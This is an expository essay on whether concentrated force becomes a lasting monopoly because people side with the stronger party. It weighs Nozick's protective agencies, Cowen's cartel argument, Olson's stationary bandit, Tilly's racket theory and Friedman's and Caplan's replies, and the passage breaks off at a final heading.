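# Does Power Settle into Lasting Monopoly Because People Side with Whoever Holds Force?

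## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In most of the world, the state commands far more force than anyone else in its territory. Force here means the ability to make others comply through violence or a credible threat of it. Political economists and political philosophers have offered several explanations of why force becomes concentrated and so often stays that way. One describes a runaway process in which a small early advantage draws people to the side that holds it, the growing side puts down its rivals, and the result is a monopoly that competition cannot end. Two other views dispute this. One holds that rivals combine against whoever gets ahead and so keep power divided. The other holds that power rests on what people expect of one another, and that the expectations that strengthen a ruler can reverse.

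Power is a broader concept than force. The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. A popular preacher or a large creditor can have power in this sense without armed followers. Weber used a narrower term, *Herrschaft* (roughly "authority" or "imperative control"), for the probability that a given group of people will obey a specific command. A big bank that dictates terms to its customers has power over them, but in Weber's sense it has authority only when its managers can give other banks orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. Weber added that the transition is gradual, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery. The distinction matters here because the argument borrows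 the word "monopoly" from markets, where a monopolist sets prices, and applies it to organisations that issue commands.

In his published lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims to be the only rightful user of physical force within a given territory. On his account, modern states began when a monarch expropriated the people who owned their own means of war, administration and finance. He called this "a complete parallel" to the way capitalist enterprises had gradually expropriated independent producers. Weber's parallel covers the suppression of rivals. The argument examined here adds that other people move towards the stronger side, and that their movement does much to create the monopoly.

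### The five steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. One party gains a small lead in force over its rivals.
2. Other people shift towards that party.
3. The party uses its larger following to suppress its rivals.
4. The lead therefore grows, which draws in more people and makes further suppression cheaper.
5. The resulting monopoly outlasts the advantage that created it.

Steps 2 to 4 form a loop. Economists speak of increasing returns when each gain makes the next easier, and the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He concluded that small or unplanned events can have large political consequences, and that some courses become almost impossible to reverse once a society has started down them. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)*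 (2008) quotes four features of politics that Pierson held responsible: the central role of collective action, the density of institutions, the chance to use political authority to enlarge differences in power, and the complexity and opacity of the subject. Where action is collective, joining a side is worthwhile only if enough others join too, which is the mechanism behind step 2. The use of authority to enlarge differences in power is step 3 almost word for word. Winning a government may well give a faction the right to withdraw its competitors' licences, which a firm does not gain by winning a market.

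The loop alone is not enough to establish step 5. Suppose that a band of fighters took a valley because only it had horses, and that a generation later everyone has them. If the band still rules, its monopoly is sticky, meaning that it has survived the loss of its original advantage, and something else must now be sustaining it. Otherwise, the band was only the strongest party for a while. One possible explanation for a sticky monopoly draws on the economic historian Douglass North, who observed, as the Sunlight Foundation also reports, that where institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. People who have built skills and careers around an order stand to lose if it ends, however it began.

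The argument's distinctive claims are that people's shifting allegiance adds to the leader's advantage (step 2) and that the resulting monopoly then persists without its cause (step 5). The existence of monopolies of force, which hardly anyone doubts, is weak evidence for the argument, because a conqueror who defeats one rival after another also ends up with a monopoly, even if nobody joins the winning side (steps 1, 3 and 4).

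### Two bakers and two armed bands

A village with two bakers illustrates the comparison with markets. One baker buys a better oven, bakes more cheaply, drives the other out of business and then raises the price of bread. Four things usually prevent this baker's monopoly from lasting.

- Entry is free. Anyone with an oven and some flour can open a new bakery, and the high price gives them a reason to.
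- Returns eventually diminish. Past a certain size the baker needs a second shop, a manager to watch it and carts to reach distant customers, and each extra loaf costs more than the last.
- Customers form their preferences independently of the seller. Those who liked rye bread before the baker's success like it still, and a newcomer can win them by baking it.
- Someone else protects property. If the baker's sons smash the newcomer's oven, a constable arrests them.

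Many ordinary markets fail one of these conditions. A telephone network becomes more useful with every subscriber, so its returns need not diminish at the usual point, and telephone monopolies have lasted for decades. Force is a harder case because all four conditions can fail at once, and each failure makes the others worse.

Now suppose a valley has no constable and two armed bands, one of 60 fighters and one of 50, that guard farms in return for grain. The fourth condition fails because protection is itself what the bands sell. The bakers could rely on a constable, but nobody has authority over the bands, so the larger one may take the farms it wants. Free entry fails too. A new baker can start with one oven and a dozen customers, but a new band of ten fighters has to survive an attack by the band of 60, which has good reason to strike while the newcomer is small.

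The next condition concerns returns. Suppose that ten fighters desert the smaller band for the larger, changing the count from 60 against 50 to 70 against 40. The gap triples from 10 to 30 without any recruits from outside. The larger band will probably lose less in its next fight than it would have before the desertions, and its protection is worth more to a farmer because fewer dangerous people remain outside it. The remaining condition concerns preferences. Unlike a villager's taste for rye, a farmer's choice between bands depends on what the neighbours do. The farmer may prefer the smaller band because it takes less grain, but if the other farmers side with the larger one, the smaller band may be gone by harvest.

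In a short note on the forum LessWrong, titled *Monopolies on the Use of Force*, one contributor asked whether force is an industry whose stable state is a single firm. A sole supplier meets little resistance, the contributor reasoned, so it can spend most of its time deciding what to do and little energy on doing it, and it can lower resistance further by restricting private weapons. Peaceable firms that face an aggressive one must either combine against it, in which case they come close to being a single firm themselves, or perish. The contributor described the note as about an hour's exploration from memory and left the question open, with failed states and urban gangs among the possible counterexamples. The note bears on entry and on returns. It makes no claim that people's preferences move towards the stronger firm, and so it gives no support to step 2. (In philosophy the best-known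 relative of this reasoning is Robert Nozick's story of competing protective agencies, firms that sell defence where no state exists, which ends in what Bader, in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, discusses as a "de facto monopoly".)

The valley example shows only that the four conditions can fail for force, not that they must. Guarding farms a day's ride away may use up more of the larger band's resources than the farms provide, in which case returns do diminish. Steep hills or cheap weapons may let ten fighters hold off sixty. The example also has only two bands. If there were a third, the two weaker bands could join forces and might then threaten the early leader.

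### Three ways to change sides

When a farmer leaves the smaller band for the larger, "preferences shift" could describe any of three things, which look alike while the ruler is strong but differ when the ruler weakens.

The farmer may be siding with the expected winner, which means supporting the stronger party because it is likely to win, with his or her own wishes unchanged. This requires no pretence, so the farmer can grumble openly about the levy and still pay it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, attributes a view of this kind to the economist Gordon Tullock, whose theory of revolution holds that people join whichever side offers them more, even if they find its programme abhorrent. Such support should shift quickly to the next likely winner, whatever that winner stands for, but only when people notice that the ruler has weakened. Weber expected something similar among a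 ruler's own staff, holding that purely material ties between a chief and his administrators make for a relatively unstable arrangement.

Alternatively, the farmer may be engaging in preference falsification, Kuran's term for publicly expressing a preference one doesn't hold because of social or political pressure. The farmer praises the larger band at the market and curses it at home. Such support should look strong long after it has faded in private, then collapse suddenly, which is the core of Kuran's theory of revolution. It also differs from simply siding with the winner in who deserts first. Lying about one's convictions is harder the further they are from what one says, so the ruler's secret enemies should desert early and sincere admirers late or never. Kuran notes that some of the Shah's supporters in Iran held out at great peril even after his fall, which people who cared only about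 being on the winning side would have had no reason to do.

The third possibility is that the farmer's wants have really changed to fit what the powerful allow or reward. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called such wants adaptive preferences and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and comes to believe that they are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought this adjustment happens unconsciously, as a response to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. Rulers can also act on people's wants deliberately. Kuran observes that revolutionary leaders try to shape private preferences as well as public ones, and that new regimes commonly go on to indoctrinate. After the Iranian revolution, for example, the universities stayed closed for two years while professors redesigned their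 courses.

If people's wants have adapted, a weakened ruler should keep much of his support, perhaps for years, and some people should defend him even when doing so harms them. How long this would last is less clear. The fox in the fable, if he dislikes the grapes only because the vine is too high, might want them again once it comes down. If people's wants change back in the same way, adaptation would delay the ruler's fall without preventing it.

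A secret ballot that voters trusted would separate people whose wants had adapted from the other two groups. Those whose wants had adapted would vote for the ruler, while those who falsify their preferences and those who merely back the likely winner would vote as they privately wished. Telling the falsifiers from the winner-backers takes different evidence, such as what people were willing to say openly beforehand and the order in which they deserted the ruler.

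Weber recognized most of this variety. He wrote that people may feign loyalty for opportunistic reasons, or submit out of weakness because they have no acceptable alternative. He set these motives aside as not decisive for classifying types of authority, but they are close to decisive for the five-step argument. Any of the three can drive step 2, since a band gains as much from a farmer who pretends as from one who believes. Step 5 is more demanding. If people support the ruler because they are betting on the winner or pretending, the monopoly lasts only as long as they expect it to last, or as long as the ruler can suppress challengers by other means. Of the three, only adapted wants would sustain the monopoly while everyone could see that the ruler was weak.

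### Holding force and holding office

So far "monopoly" has covered two situations that need separate names. A monopoly of force exists when one organisation in a territory can overrule every other user of force. Private guards and boxing clubs are compatible with it because they use force only as far as the state permits. A monopoly of rule exists when nobody can remove a particular person or group from command of that organisation. A working democracy has a monopoly of force but no monopoly of rule, since its army and police have no equals within its borders, but every few years the people who command them may have to hand over to their opponents. Weber presupposes this distinction in *Politics as a Vocation* when he defines politics as striving to share or influence power, either among states or "among groups within a state". Groups could hardly compete for power within a state if its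 monopoly of force settled who was in charge.

Weber's account of legal authority, one of his three types of authority, suggests how obedience can continue when the people in power change. Under legal authority, he wrote, people owe obedience to an impersonal legal order, and to an officeholder only within the scope of the office. When a cabinet loses an election, soldiers and police officers go on obeying the same offices with different people in them. Under charismatic authority, followers obey a leader for his supposedly exceptional personal gifts, so they have no office to transfer their obedience to.

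The five steps could operate at either level. They would produce a monopoly of force if they operated between armed bands in a valley, and a monopoly of rule if they operated among the commanders of the winning band. In the second case, the people whose shifting allegiance counts would be officers and officials more than farmers. Weber described a limiting case in which the chief and his guards share so strong an interest against their helpless subjects that the regime can drop even the pretence of legitimacy. The farmers' wishes would then matter very little compared with the guards' expectations.

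Evidence about one level is not evidence about the other. A successful coup ends one group's hold on command but may leave the army's superiority over everyone else in the country intact. A state that has lasted for centuries may have changed its rulers every few years.

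## The case that force tends to monopoly

Some of the writers who have argued that force tends to monopoly were asking whether a state can be just. Others were asking why dictatorships arise or how European kings came to control whole countries. None of them defends all five steps, and the case is strongest when their arguments are combined.

### Customers leave the agency that loses

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) set out to answer anarchists who regard every state as immoral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he took up the project after meeting the economist Murray Rothbard, the main advocate of that view. In reply, he imagined people without a state who look after their own safety and end up with something very like a state, though nobody planned it.

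The story begins with neighbours who promise to defend one another. Everyone is always on call, and when two members quarrel, each summons the rest. If the association stayed out of such quarrels, its members might split into factions and fight, so it needs a procedure for deciding who is right. Answering every alarm in person is inconvenient, so members hire specialists, and entrepreneurs start selling protection policies at different prices.

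Several agencies now work in the same area, and sooner or later one tries to punish a person whom another is defending. Nozick thought only three outcomes worth considering:

- One agency always wins the fights. The loser's clients are badly protected against the winner's clients, so they change agency.
- Each agency wins near its own headquarters. People living on the wrong side move house or change agency, and a border forms.
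- The agencies are evenly matched and want to avoid endless battles, so they agree to accept the rulings of a third party. Both survive, as parts of one court system.

Whichever happens, almost everyone in a given area ends up under a single system that judges disputes and enforces the verdicts.

Ordinary markets don't usually end in monopoly, and Nozick traced the difference to the product. The second-best car on the market still gets its owner to work. The value of protection, however, depends on how strong other people's protectors are, so the second-best agency fails whenever its client's opponent has hired the best one. Rival agencies compete for customers and also fight each other. Nozick concluded that the weaker agencies fall into a "declining spiral".

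In this spiral, people join the winner mainly to avoid being among the losers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 600 people in a valley use agency A and 400 use agency B, that any two people are equally likely to have a dispute, and that A wins every battle with B. Disputes between clients of the same agency go either way half the time. Out of 100 disputes, a client of B will have about 60 with clients of A and lose them all, and will win 20 of the 40 with fellow clients. A client of A will win 70. If 100 people then move from B to A, a client of B will win 15 and a client of A 65. Clients of both agencies now win less often, but the gap is still 50, so the next client has as much reason to leave B as the last one had. Once everybody has joined A, each person wins half of their disputes, the same as if the agencies had been evenly matched from the start.

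The example relies heavily on A always winning. If A won only 60 battles in 100, the gap would be 10 disputes in 100 however many clients A had, and B might keep its customers by charging less. The gap would widen only if new clients made A more likely to win, perhaps because their fees paid for more guards. Formal models of conflict are meant to show when that happens. Nozick asserted, without deriving it, that the lesser product loses value "disproportionately" as more people buy the better one. He therefore gives good support for step 2, that people move towards the stronger side, and a plausible sketch of step 4, that the lead grows.

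The clients in this story want safety throughout, and they side with whoever they expect to win. Nozick saw the same pattern in the origin of money. In a barter economy, people accept goods they expect others to accept, and become more willing to accept a good as others do, until one good serves as currency without any agreement.

Nozick assumes that every agency tries in good faith to respect people's rights, so suppression (step 3) plays no part in the spiral. He thought an openly predatory agency would have a harder time than a state does, because other agencies might unite against it and nobody would feel a duty to obey it or fight its battles, as many citizens do towards a state. He was less confident that a boycott of its clients would work, since people would have to know who the clients were and be willing to accept the burden of shunning them.

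The spiral doesn't explain step 5 either, since clients who back a winner will leave once it starts to lose.

### Agencies that keep the peace can keep out rivals

Some libertarian anarchists hope that evenly matched agencies will share a system of courts. The economist David Friedman, for example, argued that private agencies would rather arbitrate than fight. Another economist, Tyler Cowen, replied in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that their cooperation could itself produce a monopoly.

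Cowen's reasoning depends on what he called a network industry, in which firms must cooperate with their competitors to do business at all. Caplan (1993), an opponent of the argument, summarizes it in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* and explains the idea with credit cards. The banks that issue Visa cards compete for customers, but they all need Visa's central computer, whereas a supermarket needs nothing from the supermarket across the road. In most industries a cartel breaks down because a member secretly cuts its price or a newcomer undercuts everyone. In a network industry the members can keep both from doing business by expelling the cheat and refusing to deal with the newcomer.

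Cowen applied this to protection in his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994). People who buy protection care a great deal whether other agencies respect their own agency's decisions, whereas shoppers don't care whether their local supermarket is in a price war with its rivals. Buyers of protection will therefore pay more for an agency inside the network rather than use a cheaper one outside it.

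The network must also deal with outlaws. Cowen imagined a firm that promises never to hand over its clients for trial, however guilty they are. This promise could attract plenty of customers, so competition alone may not drive the firm out of business, and the other agencies have to cut it off or threaten it with violence. They could do the same to an honest firm that charges less. Caplan quotes this line from the 1992 article: "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly." Agencies that can act together to punish outlaws can therefore also form a cartel, which, if successful, could go on to divide the country into exclusive territories and levy taxes.

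Friedman expected there to be too many agencies for them to collude. Cowen answered that modern countries have many police forces and local governments, which still collude. He argued that the number that matters is how many bodies can give a final ruling. If that number stayed high, there would be many small governments, which he expected to merge over time.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, worked through how agencies could exclude a newcomer. They began with two agencies, Able and Baker, whose clients are in dispute. Each agency can press its client's case or back down. Each would most like to press while the other backs down, but would rather back down than fight. This gives two stable outcomes, one where Able gives way and one where Baker does, and an agency that regularly gives way loses its customers. Arbitration offers a fairer outcome,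 but the agencies must organise and set rules about who belongs, who may judge and how to punish a member that ignores a verdict.

Now a firm called Young Guns enters the market. The members vote not to admit it and forbid one another to arbitrate with it, so in every dispute it must either fight or give way. Cowen and Sutter gave several reasons why Able might not save itself trouble by striking a private deal with the newcomer. The network can expel Able and can stop hiring any arbitrator who takes such a case. Able's own clients may also leave it for a tougher member if it backs down. A protection agency that cheats on this cartel may therefore lose customers, unlike a firm that cheats on an ordinary price cartel, which gains them.

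Cowen and Sutter conceded that fixing prices takes more cooperation than arbitrating disputes, because every member would still be tempted to offer discounts. Discounts would stop mattering once a core of agencies managed to impose taxes, since taxpayers must pay, but they called this part of their story more speculative. They also offered two precedents. Medieval merchants formed guilds to defend themselves against princes who seized their goods, and the guilds often went on to keep out new merchants. American colleges founded the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to make football less violent, and in 1952 it approved measures to punish members that paid their players. These examples show that bodies created for a common purpose can end up restricting competition, though neither example shows such a body turning itself into a government.

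The central dispute is whether punishing outlaws takes the same capacity as punishing competitors. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, argue that it does not, because only some cooperation is self-enforcing. Shunning a violent firm is in each agency's own interest, but shunning a cheap and peaceful one may not be. On the other side, *Anarchy, Monopoly, and Predation*, a study of privately owned communities, argues that self-enforcing cooperation can break down when some parties are physically stronger than others.

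If Cowen is right, his argument is the best available support for step 3. It also helps with step 5, because the network can exclude a cheaper or better newcomer, so its position no longer depends on the quality of what it sells. The argument does not need step 1, since agencies of equal strength could set up the cartel, and it does not involve any change in what people want. A critique published by the Mises Institute objects that Cowen and Sutter, like most economists, look only at people's incentives and ignore the possibility that their preferences might change.

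### Why subjects may want a single thief

Cowen's customers get a monopoly they never asked for, but in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) gave a reason people might welcome one. He argued that a band of 50 or 100 people can keep the peace by agreement because each family receives a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, anyone who works for public order bears the whole burden of that work and gets about a millionth of the gain. Olson knew of no large society that had obtained order by agreement among its members.

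Olson found his alternative while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the large army of White Wolf, a roving bandit. Most people in his territory seem to have much preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, since Feng stayed and kept taxing them, while roving bandits moved on.

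Suppose a farmer can grow up to 100 sacks of grain. If bandits pass through every few weeks and take whatever they find, the farmer grows only 20 sacks, hides 10 and loses 10. If one bandit settles in the valley, keeps the others out and takes a fixed share, the farmer has a reason to grow more, though a larger share weakens that reason. The harvests below are invented to fit that pattern.

| Who takes the grain | Harvest | Taken | Kept by the farmer |
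|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passing bandits | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Settled bandit, one-fifth | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Settled bandit, one-third | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Settled bandit, one-half | 50 | 25 | 25 |

A selfish bandit chooses one-third, because that brings in the most grain. The farmer then loses three times as much grain as before but keeps six times as much. Olson called this kind of ruler a stationary bandit. The farmer can despise him and still want him to stay, so people can have a reason to prefer a monopolist even if their values haven't changed.

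The settled bandit will also pay for some public works, since he collects a third of whatever they add to the harvest. A ditch that costs him 10 sacks is worth digging if it adds more than 30. He won't dig one that adds 20, although the valley as a whole would gain.

All this depends on the ruler expecting to last. Olson observed that an autocrat who looks only one year ahead will seize any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. If an ox is worth 12 sacks and helps to produce 3 sacks of tax, a ruler who fears losing power takes the ox. Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to want their ruler to last. This favours the incumbent over even a slightly better challenger, because a contest for power makes everyone plan less far ahead.

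Not every settled ruler looks after the people he taxes. The blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), on Marginal Revolution, objects that much of the argument treats the stationary bandit as a kind of profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as reasons for doubt. Olson allowed for rulers who spend heavily on armies, prestige and conquest, but he still assumed they collected as much revenue as they could, which a ruler who starves his own taxpayers fails to do.

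Olson's account supports step 5 rather than step 2. People may prefer a stationary bandit, but he did not argue that they help him to win. He thought that governments arise from the self-interest of those who can organise the most violence, and that autocrats like to spread the claim that their subjects chose them. His reasoning against a social contract among a million people also rules out most popular revolts, because each rebel takes the full personal risk for a tiny share of the benefit. He noted that autocrats from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein survived despite inflicting terrible suffering. When an autocrat does fall, another stationary bandit often replaces him, leaving the monopoly of force in place under a new ruler. But Olson did not think autocracy inevitable. He held that it fails to form where force is so dispersed that no leader can overpower the rest.

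### States as protection rackets

Olson's bandit protects the valley from other people, but the sociologist Charles Tilly pointed out in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that governments are often a large part of the danger themselves. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to reduce it. He argued that a government therefore runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or of its own making. A simple example is a king who provokes a war and then taxes his subjects for their defense.

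Tilly drew on the economic historian Frederic Lane, who held that producing violence favours monopoly because it is cheaper on a large scale and because competition raises its costs. In Lane's model, a prince who collects 75 million pounds in taxes and spends 50 million on holding off enemies and keeping his subjects in line keeps 25 million as tribute. Some subjects profit too. A merchant who pays 10 pounds in tax for safe access to foreign markets is 5 pounds ahead of competitors abroad who pay their own princes 15. He has a good reason to back his prince, as in step 2, but a farmer who pays the same taxes and sells nothing abroad has no such reason.

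The feedback loop in Tilly's account depends more on money and administration than on popular support. A lord who wages war has to extract men, food and taxes from the people he controls. To do that he must remove or buy off local rivals, and the tax offices and police forces he sets up along the way make the next war easier to pay for. Nobody has to intend to build a state for this to happen. Success in each activity generally strengthened the others (step 4).

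Step 3 appears in the history of England and France. The Tudors broke up the great lords' private armed bands, demolished their fortresses and curbed their use of violence to settle disputes. They also discouraged tenants and dependants from cooperating with the lords, so in this case the rulers partly caused the shift of allegiance in step 2. In France, Louis XIII began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s on the advice of his minister Richelieu. Tilly estimated that the royal monopoly of force took another half-century to become effective.

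Tilly wrote that no monarch could govern anything larger than a small city-state with his own armed force alone, and that all relied on local magnates who might turn against them. Kings bought the support of many magnates with tax exemptions, honorific offices and claims on the treasury, which made the magnates' fortunes depend on the survival of the existing order. This supports step 5, even if the magnates felt no loyalty. Tilly's account also supports step 2 among the powerful. Following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, he treated a ruler's legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will back the ruler's decisions. He thought they were more likely to back a ruler who controls substantial force, partly because they fear retaliation and partly because they want a stable environment.

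Tilly thus comes closer than anyone else on this side to making the whole argument, but he admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". By his own account, the process also had limits. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers had to concede rights, courts and representative assemblies, which constrained what they could do later. The process also stopped at the border. By the later eighteenth century, most European monarchs had far more force than anyone else in their territories, but only about as much as their neighbours. If a lead in force always led to a larger one, one of them should have conquered the rest.

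### Power over what people want

The people described so far want much the same things before and after the monopoly forms. The strongest claim on this side is that power changes what people want. The political theorist Steven Lukes made this claim central to his account in *Power* (second edition, 2005), opposing a tradition going back to Weber in which power is observed when it overcomes resistance.

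Lukes distinguished three views of power, each broader than the last. In the narrowest, which he associated with the political scientist Robert Dahl, researchers learn who has power by watching who gets their way when people openly disagree. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision, so researchers should also look for grievances that get no hearing. Lukes thought this still missed the most effective use of power, which is to prevent people from having grievances at all. If farmers see the levy as part of the natural order, or can't imagine a valley without a ruling band, researchers will have no dispute to observe.

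Lukes argues that control of information, the mass media and the ordinary upbringing of children are enough to produce this. He took some of his best examples from Dahl's own study of an American city, where ordinary people in the early nineteenth century seem to have shared the patricians' belief that patricians had a right to govern. No one has to intend the result, because institutions and habits can keep an issue out of politics while the people who benefit remain unaware that there is an alternative.

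It is hard to tell a manipulated consensus from a genuine one, since contented subjects may simply have a good ruler. Lukes answered that a false consensus hides a latent conflict between the interests of the powerful and the "real interests" of those they exclude, and that evidence can refute the hypotheses behind claims about such interests. He also accepted that any definition of power depends on values, so two observers could agree about everything that happened in the valley and still disagree about whether the band had exercised power over the farmers. The five-step argument can avoid most of this dispute because it depends on whether the farmers would keep supporting a band that had visibly weakened, and that question has an answer whatever their real interests are.

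In Elster's account of adaptive preferences, people become similarly content without a ruler having to shape their wants. If a band that shapes wants through schools and censorship weakens, it may lose control of both, but the adults it has already taught will keep their convictions for some time. People who, like Elster's fox, had only stopped wanting what they couldn't reach might start wanting it again sooner.

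The economist Samuel Bowles gave a third account in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998). He argued that markets and other economic institutions not only allocate goods but also shape people's values and tastes, partly by affecting how the young learn and which traits help people succeed. In the valley, children who grow up under the band would learn the habits that succeed there and teach them to their own children. The band's rule could then continue even after it lost the horses that first won it. Bowles was writing about economic institutions, so applying his argument to armed rule is an inference.

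Changes in what people want would be the strongest support for step 5, since they could outlast a ruler's visible weakness. But Lukes, Elster and Bowles don't claim that people come to want what a ruler wants because he has the most fighters. A church, a newspaper or an employer could shape wants in the same ways without armed followers.

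## The case that rivals keep power divided

The valley in the earlier example had only two bands, so the smaller one had no possible ally. If there are ten, a leading band that attacks another alarms the other eight, and a farmer who dislikes the leading band can take his grain to a different one. The opposing view rests on these two possibilities. Economists who favour private protection have mostly argued that many agencies can survive side by side. Scholars of international politics and of foraging peoples have argued that weaker parties join forces against whoever gets ahead.

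### Room for ten thousand agencies

*The Machinery of Freedom* (Friedman 1995, first published in 1973) denies that the strongest agency would take over the rest. Battles are expensive, and they endanger customers whose front yards become the battlefield. Those customers will find "a less flamboyant protector", and an agency without customers can't pay its troops. Friedman asks readers to imagine that everyone lives in a trailer and can move abroad for free. A French president who announced conscription and a war tax would wake up to a nearly empty country.

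Nozick's customers can switch agencies as easily as Friedman's, but they leave the agency that loses rather than the one that fights. Which of them is right depends on how many battles the winner has to fight. Fighting over every theft would ruin an agency, but fighting twice could be worthwhile if everybody then gave way. Cowen and Sutter argue that because agencies meet repeatedly, each has more reason to fight at the start to settle who will back down later. The peace that follows would then reflect their relative strength.

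Friedman put more weight on the number of agencies. If two or three covered the whole United States, they might conspire to become a government. If there were 10,000, the customers of any group that tried it would "hire someone else to protect them against their protectors". He guessed that the number would be nearer 10,000 than 3, because he inferred from the performance of existing police forces that an agency with a million customers would be far too big to be efficient. With the American population of 1973, 10,000 agencies would have had about 20,000 customers each, and none could have come close to overruling the rest.

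This guess concerns the cost of police work, and fighting may be different. In a 2005 comment on the economics site Econlib, Friedman wrote that economies of scale probably extend to larger sizes for violent conflict than for enforcing rights. The prospects for competing agencies therefore depend on whether they mainly fight or enforce rights. Friedman's concession is a large one, because a single agency that turns to conquest could force its neighbours to prepare for war as well.

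The available evidence is about guarding by private security firms. If Nozick was right about scale, these firms should be larger and fewer where the state regulates them least. *Do Economies of Scale Exist in Private Protection?* reports evidence against this. But these firms work under a state that would stop them from attacking their competitors, so the finding is weak evidence about agencies that could attack theirs.

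Friedman was commenting on an Econlib post in which Caplan answered a student who had asked why states have lasted for thousands of years if economies of scale are so weak. Caplan argued that early communities were so small that each had room for only one defence firm, which soon became a government. Markets later grew large enough for thousands of firms, but by then the government could jail anyone who tried to start one. Caplan, a leading critic of the monopoly argument, thus accepts something very close to step 5, a monopoly that outlives its cause. Another commenter, Mike Linksvayer, found the answer weak because more places than medieval Iceland should have escaped monopoly if the case for it had been fading for so long. Even if Caplan is right, he has shown only that competition could last once it started, and a government already in place would still have to let it start.

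### Agreeing on a judge and fixing a price

Cowen worried that many agencies, linked in a network, could still behave as one. Friedman (1994) replied in *Law as a Private Good*. As Cowen reports it, Friedman thought that honest agencies need not use violence against an outlaw firm, because the outlaw has to fight over every dispute and the expense drives it out of business. If so, the honest agencies never need to build the joint force that Cowen feared they would turn on competitors.

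Friedman also expected outlaws to fail because stolen goods are usually worth less to the thief than to the victim. If a loom is worth 100 to a weaver and 40 to a thief, the weaver will pay more to keep it than the thief will to take it, so the weaver's agency can outspend the thief's. This reasoning works less well for taxes. A sack of grain feeds a soldier as well as it feeds a farmer, so a band that lives on grain can afford to spend nearly as much on taking it as the farmers can on keeping it.

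Friedman also doubted that agencies would need a network. In a passage quoted by the Libertarian Institute, he described each pair of agencies agreeing in advance on a court for disputes between their customers. Caplan gave reasons why such two-sided contracts might be enough. Most crime is local, so the 20 or so firms in Los Angeles would deal with one another often and with firms in Boston rarely. Each crime also has its own witnesses and circumstances, so a central body would save much less than Visa's computer does on millions of nearly identical payments. And a firm that the others expelled could still patrol streets and guard buildings. Caplan pictured perhaps 10 to 30 weak networks but admitted that this was speculative.

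His later work with Stringham focuses on incentives inside a network. Suppose two agencies each earn 10 a month if they send their disputes to a judge, and 4 if either refuses and they fight. Neither gains by refusing. Now suppose they agree to raise their prices. Each earns 15 if both keep the agreement. If one secretly offers discounts, it earns 20 and the other earns 5. If both do, each earns 10. An agency therefore earns 5 more by cheating, whatever the other does. So the agreement about judges enforces itself but the agreement about prices doesn't, a distinction Caplan and Stringham draw against Cowen.

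Repeated dealings blur this contrast. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes Michael Taylor's finding that people can cooperate without a state if the long-run gains exceed what they could get by cheating now. This helps agencies keep the peace without a network. It also helps them keep prices up, since an agency may decide not to offer a discount if it expects its rival to match it.

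The contrast also makes peacekeeping look easier than it sometimes is. The medieval guilds that Cowen and Sutter cite protected merchants by boycotting princes who stole from them. As trade fell, a prince had more reason to treat each remaining merchant well, so every merchant was tempted to break the boycott. To maintain it, the guild needed the same discipline as a cartel and had to be able to expel merchants who broke it.

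Caplan and Stringham cite the Suffolk Bank of Boston, which ran a system for clearing other banks' notes in nineteenth-century New England. Some members resented its high-handed rules, and many of them moved to a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, when it opened in 1858. The case shows that members can desert a network that abuses its position, though the Suffolk Bank had no armed force to stop them from leaving.

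### When the network can use force

The incentives change if, as Cowen feared, the network uses force against firms that break a cartel. In the pricing example, a firm gains 5 by cheating. If the network catches half of the cheats and fines those it catches 12 each, the expected fine is 6, which is more than the gain, so cheating no longer pays. Enough force can therefore make price-fixing serve each firm's interest too.

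Someone still has to collect the fines, and Caplan observed that a firm that punishes a discounter benefits the whole industry without being paid for it. Suppose a raid on a discounter costs 10 and raises the industry's profits by 200. Each of 100 equal agencies would gain only 2, so none would carry out the raid alone. An agency with half the market would gain 100, so it would. Caplan's objection therefore works best among agencies of equal size and weakens when one is already well ahead, which is the situation the five-step argument starts from.

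It also works badly once the agencies have put their guards under a joint command, because the commander can then order them against a different target without needing anyone to volunteer. Caplan expected the agencies to share little beyond their procedures. Cowen's inference looks sound if they pool their weapons, but if they keep them separate, each agency can refuse to join a raid, and it remains hard to move from settling disputes to running a cartel.

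Friedman claimed only that his system would be safer than the existing one, in which police and soldiers hold most of the weapons. He thought it would put in charge people who are good at pleasing customers rather than people who like power. Cowen doubted that the two groups differ much in temperament, and thought businessmen might carry out a coup more efficiently, since the owners of a private network could keep the profits.

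In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers, and with Caplan that networks might be weak. But he thought even a small chance of severe collusion would put most people off. He therefore proposed private police and courts under antitrust rules, with a central government to enforce the rules and defend the country. That government would have to be able to overrule every agency, so his remedy for collusion is itself a monopoly of force, which he hoped public opinion would restrain.

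### Combining against the strongest

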